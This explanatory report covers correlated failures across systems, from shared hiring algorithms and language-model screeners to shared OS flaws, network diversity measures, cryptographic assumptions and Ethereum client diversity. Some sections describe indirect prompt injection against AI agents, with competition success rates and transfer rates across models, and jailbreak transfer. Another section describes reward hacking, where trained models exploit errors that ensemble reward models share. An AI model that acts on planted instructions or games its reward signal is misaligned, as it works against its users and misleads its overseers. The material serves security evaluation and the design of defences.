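Because people applied to different positions, Bommasani and colleagues used the rejection rates of each applicant's positions to calculate that person's chance of being rejected every time if the decisions were independent. They then averaged these chances over everyone with the same number of applications. For every number of applications, more people were rejected every time than this calculation predicted. Among those who applied four times, 10% were rejected all four times, whereas four independent decisions at the average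 rejection rate would give about 3%.

According to the study's abstract, 4% of people who applied ten times were rejected every time. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so this figure represents about 21 people. The general finding is much better supported, since more than 500,000 people applied at least twice.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom got results. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers repeated the calculation with models drawn from those that had assessed people with overlapping applications. An applicant would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

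These results show that rejections at different positions are linked, but not that the vendor's models share mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. If some people were poorly suited to everything they applied for, unconnected employers would also have rejected them more often than the baseline predicts.

To support their baseline, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Universal rejection was about as common there as independence predicts. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. This result is therefore poor evidence that separate employers would treat real applicants independently.

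A better comparison would put the same people through another vendor's screening. The existing data might also allow a partial test, because applicants who return after 330 days have to play the games again. If rejections are more strongly correlated between applications that use the same game session than between applications that use different ones, reusing the results is part of the cause. Someone who played badly on one day would then have a lower chance in every application over the next eleven months.

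To measure racial disparities, Bommasani and colleagues used the four-fifths rule of American employment regulators. A position fails if one group is selected at less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 58.3% from white applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the combined results pass.

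The picture changes when each position is tested separately:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that fail the test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Further recommendations if rates at those positions were equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Combining positions hides these disparities because a large gap at one position is averaged with many small ones. The figures cover only applicants who stated their race, about 40% of the total, and only positions with at least 30 such applicants. American regulators can open an investigation on such evidence without any measure of applicants' quality. But the test compares groups at one position at a time, so it does not show whether the same Black applicants were repeatedly rejected.

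### Employers that use different language models

Employers could try to avoid shared rejections by choosing different AI models. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 language models that rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had picked a quarter of applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got no interview.

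If all 20 firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Choosing models at random therefore removed most of the exclusion, but left far more than independent decisions about applicants would have. Exclusion was slightly higher when firms chose only from one company's models, or only from each company's newest model, than when they chose from all 20 models.

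Random choice is not the ideal, however, since twenty perfect recruiters who agreed on the best quarter of applicants would also shut out 75%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable because some résumés are a poor fit. They rated 450 résumé-job pairs by hand and subtracted these ratings from the models' ratings. The differences correlated at about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. This suggests that the models share mistakes, but errors in the human ratings probably inflate the figure, as shared outcomes did in Spiro's forecasting study.

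Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten language models a job advertisement and two invented candidates and asked which candidate to interview. They showed each pair in eight versions that differed only in one candidate's name and graduation date, which signal race, sex and age. To control for qualifications, they kept the skills, degree subject and job history the same. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

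The systemic exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it. Much of the increase may reflect better judgement, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and other qualifications, so they agreed more about who was the weaker candidate. But the rate after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the candidate's race, sex and age. Qualifications can't explain that range, since every candidate appeared in all eight versions. Age accounted for most of the range, and eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training.

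The overall correlation between models combines shared bias with other agreement, but Bone and colleagues also measured the two separately. For shared bias, they compared how much each model's callback rate changed when the same candidate appeared to be older, Black or female. For other agreement, they averaged each candidate's callback rate over the eight versions, which removes the effect of those signals, and compared the averages between models.

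Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), found less cause for concern when they tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models' predictions were similar, but people were rarely excluded with no recourse. Changing the prompt alone made a single model's predictions somewhat more varied.

These results need not conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, because unanimous rejection becomes rarer as more systems have to agree. Suppose 48 of 50 models reject someone. Two models would accept that person, but an applicant encounters only a few of the 50. If the person applies to five firms that each pick one of the models at random, the chance that all five reject them is 0.96^5, or about 82%. A study should therefore count rejections across as many systems as a person is likely to encounter.

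### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

Sharing an algorithm can also harm the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can both make worse hires when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own method.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can use its own private ranking or one that a vendor sells to both. All the rankings contain errors, but the errors in the private rankings are independent of each other.

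Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. In one standard model of errors, the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order. A higher φ means a more accurate ranking. If φ is 2, each additional pair in the wrong order halves the probability. Let the private rankings have a φ of 2 and the shared ranking a φ of 2.15. The average results are:

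| | Value of first hire | Value of second hire | Total | Best candidate gets no job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private rankings | 2.429 | 2.054 | 4.483 | 11.6% |
| One shared ranking | 2.466 | 2.000 | 4.466 | 12.9% |

The shared ranking improves the first hire but makes the second worse. If it puts the best candidate last, neither firm will hire that person. With private rankings, the second firm judges candidates separately and may hire someone the first firm wrongly passed over.

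Each firm would still choose the shared ranking. If each firm is equally likely to hire first, each gets an average value of 2.241 when both use private rankings. If one firm switches to the shared ranking and its rival does not, the firm that switches gets 2.272. Once the rival has switched, a firm gets 2.233 from the shared ranking and 2.230 from its own. Both firms therefore adopt the shared ranking and get 2.233, less than the 2.241 they would get with private rankings.

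In this example, the effect occurs only if the shared ranking's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better with its own private ranking. Above it, the shared ranking is accurate enough to produce better hires overall than two private rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of private accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

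Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of errors. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by choosing one candidate at a time, with better candidates more likely to come first. In this model, the second firm does equally well with the shared ranking or an equally accurate one of its own. In one case with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors, sharing a ranking was better than using equally accurate independent rankings.

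The losses in these examples are small. The total above falls by 0.4%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with normally distributed errors in which the total falls by about 4%, but they can also construct cases in which the firms lose far more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

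Firms could also share a ranking without losing their separate information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes simulations in which all firms used one ranking that combined many algorithms. This produced the best hires, followed closely by separate algorithms, while a single shared algorithm did worse. But every firm would still reject the people at the bottom of the combined ranking.

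### What applicants gain and lose

A shared ranking does not necessarily leave more people without work. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market with many firms, a fixed number of jobs and too many applicants. Firms that lose a candidate to a rival go further down their lists until they have filled every job. Sharing a ranking therefore changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. In Kim and colleagues' interview simulation, firms could not interview anyone outside their top quarter, so the 20% figure is not a forecast of unemployment.

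Peng and Garg find that applicants gain on average from a shared ranking. Anyone who scores high enough for one firm scores high enough for all, so they can take the job they like best. With separate rankings, an applicant may get only one offer, perhaps from one of the firms they like least.

Not everyone shares this gain. When firms rank applicants separately, a strong applicant needs only one good score among many, so the firms together hire almost exactly the best people, as long as very large errors are rare. One bad score in a shared ranking can exclude a strong applicant everywhere. Some applicants are more likely to get their favourite job under a shared ranking but also more likely to get no job at all, so which system they prefer depends on how much risk they will accept. The model assumes that all firms value the same qualities and does not cover racial or other biases that a shared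 ranking might spread.

Applying widely also helps less when firms share a model. When firms rank applicants separately, each application is another chance of a good score, which favours people who are able to make many. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When firms' preferences were random, someone who made 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who made one. When all the firms used the same language model, they were only about twice as likely. Applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better when the firms shared a model, as Peng and Garg had predicted.

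Among the arrangements with language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, measured by how often they hired the applicants whom people had rated highest. They did best with the newest model from each company. Those models were more alike than models chosen at random, but they were also more accurate, and in this market accuracy helped the firms more than variety did.

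## Testing for a weakness that one attacker or optimiser could use everywhere

Random tests are good at finding frequent failures. Suppose ten programs all fail on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding such an input, and would need about three billion inputs for a 95% chance. A failure this rare hardly matters if it occurs only by chance, but an attacker needs to find it only once.

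A directed search can take far fewer attempts than random testing if the systems' responses show how close an input is to causing a failure. Suppose the failure occurs only when an input contains nine particular digits, so a random guess has a one in a billion chance of being right. If the program responds slightly differently whenever one more digit is correct, a searcher can find the digits one at a time in at most 90 tries. Without such clues, the searcher does no better than a random tester, unless the code is available to read. Two populations with the same all-fail rate can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to attack, and a tester has to run a search to find out which is easier.

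### How to run a transfer test

The tester divides the systems into two groups. Searchers may probe the systems in one group, up to a fixed number of attempts, but they never see the others. When they find an attack, the tester runs it unchanged on every system and records the results in a transfer table. Finally, the tester looks for the smallest set of attacks that together defeat every system.

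The held-back systems represent products that an attacker cannot practise on. Searchers tend to adjust an attack until it works on the systems they practise on, so success there is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. An AI model can also respond differently each time it receives the same input, so the tester should run each attack several times on every system, including the one where the searchers found it.

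Suppose the banking regulator lets searchers probe products 1, 6 and 9 of its ten assistants and holds back the other seven. They find four attacks:

| Attack | Found on | Products it defeats | Held-back products it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5 of 7 |
| B | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 of 7 |
| C | 6 | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 3 of 7 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 0 of 7 |

Attacks A, C and D together defeat all ten products. No smaller set does, because only A defeats product 4, only C defeats product 6 and only D defeats product 9. If serious harm begins when more than half of the products fail, A alone is enough to cause it. Attack C also defeats product 10, which does not use model M, so an inventory of base models would not have predicted that result.

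The attacks in the table defeat an average of 36% of the held-back products, but this figure is a poor summary. The average would be the same if A had defeated all ten products and the other three attacks had defeated only three held-back products between them, but an attacker would then need one attack instead of three.

Three is only an upper limit on the number of attacks needed, because further searching might find one attack that defeats everything. The regulator should therefore publish the number of attempts, the searchers' skills and the access they had. If the searchers find nothing, the regulator can't calculate an upper limit on the risk as it could after random tests, because the searchers' attempts are not a random sample of what an attacker might try.

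### Transfer rates between AI models

The best recent figures come from attacks on AI agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file to make an agent that reads it act against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants had not run out of attacks when the competition ended.

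The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on where the participants had found each attack:

| Model on which participants found the attacks | Share that worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

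An attack that defeats the most resistant model is likely to defeat the others too, while attacks on a weak model often work only on other weak models. A tester who looks for attacks only on the weakest model could therefore badly underestimate the shared risk.

The 44% to 81% range comes from only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, which probably raised the transfer rates. Gemini 3 Pro is the closest to a held-out system, since it was not in the competition, and 16% of the attacks worked on it. All these models are now at least a generation old, and participants knew more about each scenario than a real attacker normally would, so the figures are better evidence of how attacks transfer between models than of today's risk.

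One person can find a widely shared weakness. One participant contributed 63 successful, nearly identical attacks, which together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

Attacks can transfer between two models at a high rate even if the models don't share a weakness, because the attacks may be strong in general or the target model weak in general. Of all the attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, so a rate of 55% for attacks found on some other model would not be unusual. Only 2.5% of all the attacks worked on Opus 4.5. Only those found on Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, worked on it more than 10% of the time. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were also resistant, but attacks found on them worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time. This comparison is better evidence of a weakness shared within the Claude family than the raw rate is.

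*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern from an earlier competition, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. The researchers concluded that there was a risk of correlated failures across AI systems.

Earlier attacks also transferred between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites work in which attacks developed on two open models worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and the first Claude, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. Those attacks were meant to get forbidden answers out of chatbots, so the rates are not directly comparable with the ones for agents.

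### Why attacks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for an explanation in the way models represent text internally. They tested 20 open-weight models from three families on 10,329 attack prompts, taking ten responses to each. They also gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If G_1 and G_2 are the sets of neighbouring pairs found in two models, the similarity of the models is

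number of pairs in both G_1 and G_2 / number of pairs in either.

If each set has 100 pairs and they share 60, for example, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

They then measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer by this measure. But some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer, so finding that two models represent text differently does not rule out a common weakness. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

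Models that are alike internally may also be alike in other ways, which could explain this correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore trained some models to imitate models from other families, using only those models' answers to harmless questions. The models became more alike internally, and attacks on the imitator worked more often on the original. This is good evidence that similarity helps to cause transfer. The result also matters for inventories, because the lineage tests described earlier class an imitator as independent of the model it imitates.

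### Security flaws that operating systems share

Searching for flaws takes a lot of work, but for widely used software other people have already done much of it and published the results. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) used the US National Vulnerability Database to count the flaws that 11 server operating systems shared between 1994 and 2011. They removed vague, disputed and duplicate entries by hand, which left 2,270 flaws. They wanted to know whether a service that runs on several machines and can survive the loss of some could resist an attacker with one exploit that nobody else knows about.

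They counted shared flaws for fully equipped servers and for stripped-down ones. The stripped-down count leaves out flaws in applications and flaws that an attacker can't use over a network. The table gives six of the 55 pairs:

| Pair | Flaws in each system | Shared, fully equipped | Shared, stripped-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
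| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 and 495 | 10 | 3 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 153 and 213 | 2 | 0 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems from the same family shared far more flaws than those from different families. Windows 2003 had 84% of the known flaws in Windows 2008, while OpenBSD and Debian, which are from different families, had almost none in common. About a third of all pairs shared no flaws when the systems were stripped down.

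Few flaws affected larger groups. Of the 180 shared flaws in stripped-down systems, 130 affected two systems, 43 affected three and seven affected four or more. The most widespread flaw affected six systems, three from the BSD family and three versions of Windows. It was in how they handled TCP, a basic Internet protocol, and it let an attacker make a machine unavailable.

Garcia and colleagues tested whether past counts of shared flaws could predict later ones. They used records up to 2009 to choose groups of four operating systems, then checked those groups against the records for 2010 and 2011. One group for fully equipped servers, made up of OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003, had two shared flaws in those two years. The groups they chose by the same method for stripped-down servers had no shared flaws in that period.

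These counts can be too high or too low. The database contains no working exploits, and a report may list several systems without anyone having confirmed the flaw in each. Even if all of them have the flaw, an attacker may need a different exploit for each one, in which case the counts would overstate the danger.

Vulnerability records can also understate how similar two systems are. Researchers examine popular products more closely, so two rarely studied systems may seem to share no flaws because nobody has looked for them. OpenSolaris, for example, had only 31 known flaws. A flaw in a shared component may be recorded under the component's name rather than under the operating systems that contain it. The list of affected systems can also be incomplete. Red Hat was not among the six systems listed for the TCP flaw, but Garcia and colleagues found a notice on its website that some releases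 were affected.

The choice of database also affects the results. Garcia and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,356 notes from another US source, which found that 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor. That analysis covered all kinds of software and a much smaller set of reports. Garcia and colleagues describe their own results as prima facie evidence for diversity, which seems fair. The absence of a known shared flaw helps when choosing between two pairs of systems, but an attacker might still need only one exploit.

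### Counting the exploits an intruder needs

A transfer table treats every system as a separate target. In a network, an intruder often has to break into one machine to reach another, so the arrangement of the machines matters as well as their software. *Network Diversity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposes three measures that account for progressively more of this.

Their simplest measure is

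d_1 = effective number of kinds of software / number of copies installed,

where the effective number is the order-1 number, e^H. A network with two copies each of two programs has an effective number of 2 and a d_1 of 2/4, or 0.5. This measure ignores the connections between machines. Suppose three web servers run the same program and all use files on one storage server. Replacing two of the programs with different ones raises d_1, but a worm that gets into any of the three servers can still spread to the others through the shared files.

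The second measure looks at the routes by which an intruder could reach an important machine:

d_2 = fewest distinct exploits on any route / fewest steps on any route.

An example from Zhang and colleagues has six routes to the target. One goes through a web server, then a remote-login service on a second machine, then a web server on the target. This route takes three steps but only two distinct exploits, because the two web servers run the same software. No route has fewer steps or needs fewer exploits, so d_2 is 2/3. If every program were different, an intruder would need at least three exploits instead of two.

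The numerator is more informative than the ratio. A network that requires four exploits over a shortest route of six steps also scores 2/3, but breaking into it takes twice as many exploits. The calculation uses the fewest exploits and the fewest steps even when they occur on different routes. Finding the exact values can take too long in a large network, so an evaluator would use an approximation.

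Counting only the easiest route misses the benefit that an intruder gets from having several. The third measure therefore uses probabilities:

d_3 = lowest probability of a successful attack that changing the shared software could achieve / actual probability.

Suppose an intruder has an 8% chance of being able to exploit a given program, and an exploit for it works on any particular copy 90% of the time. For two different programs, Zhang and colleagues give each an independent 8% chance of falling. The effect of variety depends on whether the intruder must get through both machines or can choose either:

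| | Same program on both machines | Different programs |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder must break into both | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 6.5% | 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% |
| Breaking into either is enough | 0.08 × (1 − 0.1²) = 7.9% | 1 − 0.92² = 15.4% |

Variety cuts the risk by a factor of ten in the first row, where d_3 is 0.0064/0.0648, or about 0.1. In the second row, variety nearly doubles the risk, as in the series systems described at the start. The network with identical programs is already the safer one in that row, so its d_3 is 1.

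Zhang and colleagues derived the nominal 8% from a scale for rating the severity of flaws, not from the observed frequency of attacks. The third measure is therefore more suitable for comparing possible network layouts than for estimating how often intruders will succeed. All three measures also depend on knowing which programs the same exploit can compromise, and a transfer test or a database of flaws can supply only part of that information.

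### Reward models that share errors

Training can also find a common weakness without an attacker. Developers often train a language model to give answers that score higher on a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If the reward model overrates some kinds of bad answer, the language model will tend to produce more of them, which is called reward hacking.

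One possible defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose five models score each answer and training uses the average. An error of 5 points by one model raises the average by 1 point, while an error of 2 points shared by all five raises it by 2. Training therefore rewards the shared error more, even though it is smaller in each model. Using the lowest of the five scores instead would remove the single model's error but not the shared one.

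Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this defence on three tasks: summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per task and size.

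This design let them compare pretraining ensembles, whose five members come from separate pretraining runs, with fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members all come from the same pretrained model.

On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models in each set were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both for the online posts and for the assistant task.

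The researchers used the largest reward models to select the best of several candidate summaries of online posts, then had a larger model compare each choice with a summary written without this selection. The selected summary won this often:

| Reward models used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90% |

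Separate pretraining helped more than separate fine-tuning. But the larger model was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it could have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model not trained on those preferences. The results again favoured the ensembles overall, but this model detected more reward hacking when the researchers used the scores to train the language model.

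Ensembles did not stop the language model from exploiting errors that all the reward models shared. The helpful assistant began to format about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When training rewarded factual agreement with the source, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made contradictions less likely. The ensemble did not flag these changes as uncertain, because its members all scored them as improvements.

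Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data. Optimisation moves answers far from that data, to places where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A test on ordinary answers would not reveal this shared error. A better test would optimise against some of the reward models and score the results with others trained on different data, just as a transfer test uses held-back systems.

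In another 2023 study, Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles, but they used artificial preference labels instead of human ones. Later research has concentrated on making ensembles more efficient or more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs in which several small scoring units share one large model, each member makes its own compact adjustments to a common model, or developers average the weights of separately trained models. One study it cites found that compact adjustments were more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring units alone. Other work divides a reward model into specialised parts and chooses among them for each prompt.

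Many of these designs save money by sharing more of the model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the early work on compact adjustments and weight averaging varied only the fine-tuning. In their own experiments, varying only the fine-tuning gave less protection than separate pretraining. An evaluator should therefore check whether a cheaper ensemble still has the variety that makes ensembles useful.

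### One mathematical assumption behind many programs

Programs can also share a weakness that is in none of their code. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Two companies can write encryption software separately and in different programming languages, but if both products rely on the same problem, both will become insecure if somebody learns to solve it. Random tests would not reveal this weakness, because both programs do exactly what their specifications require.

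On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had already reported them to the US government. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

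They did not name the algorithms, say how much computing an attack would need, or say whether both companies had found the same weaknesses. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore can't count the affected programs or test whether longer keys would protect them. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests the problem is in the older public-key methods, which let two computers set up a secure connection without first sharing a secret. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), says a move from such methods, based on RSA and elliptic curves, to methods based on new mathematical problems is already under way.

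Anthropic had disclosed much more about two earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the targets as HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers keys. A small theoretical speed-up, like the one against AES, is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts must still check that the proof addresses the right question.

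Withholding the December methods gives operators time to replace the affected cryptography before others can copy the attacks, but others could still find the same weaknesses themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A third discovery is more plausible because two companies made such discoveries separately. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

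The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* reports that American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as the goal for the wider change. Even a fast replacement would not protect encrypted information that has already been copied, and the National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting such information to decrypt later.

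An inventory that lists only vendors and software libraries would miss this kind of common cause. It also needs separate entries for the mathematical problem behind each product's encryption and the kind of data the encryption protects. Post-quantum methods need an entry for the mathematical problem too, since many programs will rely on the same ones. The attack on HAWK came while it was still a proposal, before organisations depended on it.

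## Creating variety and deciding whether it is worth the cost

An operator who finds that several systems fail together can try to make them more varied. The available methods change different things, so they remove different common causes:

| Method | What changes | What the systems still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random memory layout | Where a program keeps its code and data in memory | The program itself, including mistakes in its logic |
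| Different suppliers | The product | Standards, and often libraries, cloud providers or base models |
| Separate teams | The code | The specification, the hard inputs and common misconceptions |
| Deliberately different methods or specifications | How each system solves the problem | The incoming data and any settings that come from outside |
| Separate training data | The examples a model learns from | Gaps and biases common to all the sources |

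Random memory layout takes little effort to use because a computer can apply it automatically when it loads a program. Many attacks work only if the attacker knows where part of the program sits in memory. If the layout is different, the same attack usually crashes the program instead. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Schneider (2008) points out that this replaces a break-in with an outage, which doesn't help if the service has to keep running. For example, an attack that works on one layout in 256 and reaches 10,000 machines would take over about 39 of them and crash the rest. Random layout also doesn't protect against flaws that don't depend on memory addresses, such as the one in Log4j.

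Using different suppliers exploits variety that the market has already produced. Baudry and Monperrus describe a system that sent suspicious files to several antivirus products at once. It detected 98% of 7,220 malicious programs and did better than a single product in 35% of cases. Another group ran three different web servers on three operating systems as an intrusion detector. The detector raised few false alarms when the group replayed a month of requests to a campus website, about 800,000 in all.

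Separate teams often make the same mistakes, as tests of N-version programs showed. A manager can require each team to use a different algorithm or data structure, in the hope that their programs will fail on different inputs. Researchers call this enforced diversity.

### Ethereum's independently written clients

Ethereum is one of the largest working examples of variety created by separate teams building the same kind of software. It is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. People who help run it deposit its currency, ether (ETH), and operate validators, which vote on new blocks of transactions. Each validator depends on an execution client, a program that processes transactions, and a consensus client, a program that handles the votes. Several teams write clients of each kind to a common specification.

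A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. After that, reversing it would destroy a large share of all deposits. The effect of a bug therefore depends on how much of the network runs the faulty client, as eth2book's *Diversity* explains:

| Faulty client's share | What a serious bug can do |
|---|---|
| Less than one-third | Blocks still become final, and the affected validators lose some income |
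| More than one-third | Blocks stop becoming final, and validators that aren't voting pay growing penalties |
| About half | The ledger splits into two versions, and each can become final after three to four weeks |
| About two-thirds or more | An incorrect ledger can become final within about 13 minutes |

The split takes weeks because it depends on the penalties. On each version of the ledger, half of the validators appear absent and gradually lose their deposits. Once those validators have lost half their deposits, the other half holds 50/(50 + 25), or two-thirds, of what remains and can finalize blocks on its own.

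If validators helped to finalise an incorrect ledger and then switched to the correct one, their new votes would contradict their old ones. The network punishes this by taking some or all of a validator's deposit, which is called slashing. The penalty is larger when many validators break the rules at about the same time, so operators have a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. The staking company Kiln estimates that a 12-hour outage costs each validator only about 0.002 ETH, or $6, if the faulty client's share is small enough that the network can keep finalising blocks.

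Consensus clients don't reliably identify themselves, so researchers infer which one produced each block. The tool Blockprint does this with a classifier trained on data about the rewards in each block, which depend partly on the votes the client included. *Blockprint Accuracy Study* (Somoza, Mohandas-Daryanani and Bautista-Gomez, 2024) tested it on blocks from six known clients. The original type of classifier was right about 91.5% of the time, and a neural network reached about 95.5% with more training data. But a network that scored 94.6% on clients with default settings scored only 87.6% when the clients were set to listen to all the channels that carry votes. It often misclassified blocks from the Nimbus client as coming from others, such as Grandine. Retraining on both settings raised accuracy to as much as 96.1%.

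Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly distort the measured shares of small clients. Suppose Nimbus has 9% of the network and Grandine has 1%. If the classifier labels a tenth of Nimbus's blocks as Grandine's, Grandine's measured share almost doubles, to 1.9%.

*Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's website, gives these shares for October 2025:

| Consensus client | Share | Execution client | Share |
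|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 42.7% | Geth | 41% |
| Prysm | 30.9% | Nethermind | 38% |
| Teku | 13.9% | Besu | 16% |
| Nimbus | 8.7% | Erigon | 3% |
| Others | 3.8% | Reth | 2% |

The same page also states that Geth has around 85% and that most of the network runs Prysm, but these statements contradict its charts and are probably left over from earlier years. If the charts are right, three clients were above one-third. Because the thresholds apply to single clients, the most useful diversity score here is the effective number at infinite order, which is 1 divided by the largest share. This score was 2.3 for consensus clients and 2.4 for execution clients, and it has to be above 3 for every client to be below one-third.

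### Client failures on the main network

Two execution clients failed in January 2024. On January 6, an estimated 70% of Besu nodes stopped processing blocks, according to Hyperledger, the open-source project behind Besu. Its developers had seen the bug on a test network in December and released what they thought was a fix, but their tests did not cover one of the ways Besu processes blocks. On January 21, some versions of Nethermind began to reject valid blocks. Participation, the share of validators whose votes were arriving, fell to around 90% and stayed below 95% for about two hours, according to Figment's *Navigating the Nethermind Execution Client Issue*. Neither bug stopped blocks from becoming final.

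Nethermind failed again on December 3, 2025, just after a network upgrade called Fusaka. *Fusaka Fork Downtime*, an operator's report, describes moving the affected validators to spare machines that ran Geth. All the validators recovered within 45 minutes. Spare machines that also ran Nethermind would probably have rejected the same block.

About five hours later, old votes that took a lot of computing to check overwhelmed nearly all Prysm nodes. *Mainnet postmortems*, published by Prysm's developer, Offchain Labs, reports that participation fell to 75%. Over 42 voting rounds, or about four and a half hours, 248 of the 1,344 expected blocks were missing, and validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. Blocks continued to become final, but would have stopped becoming final if Prysm had run more than a third of the network.

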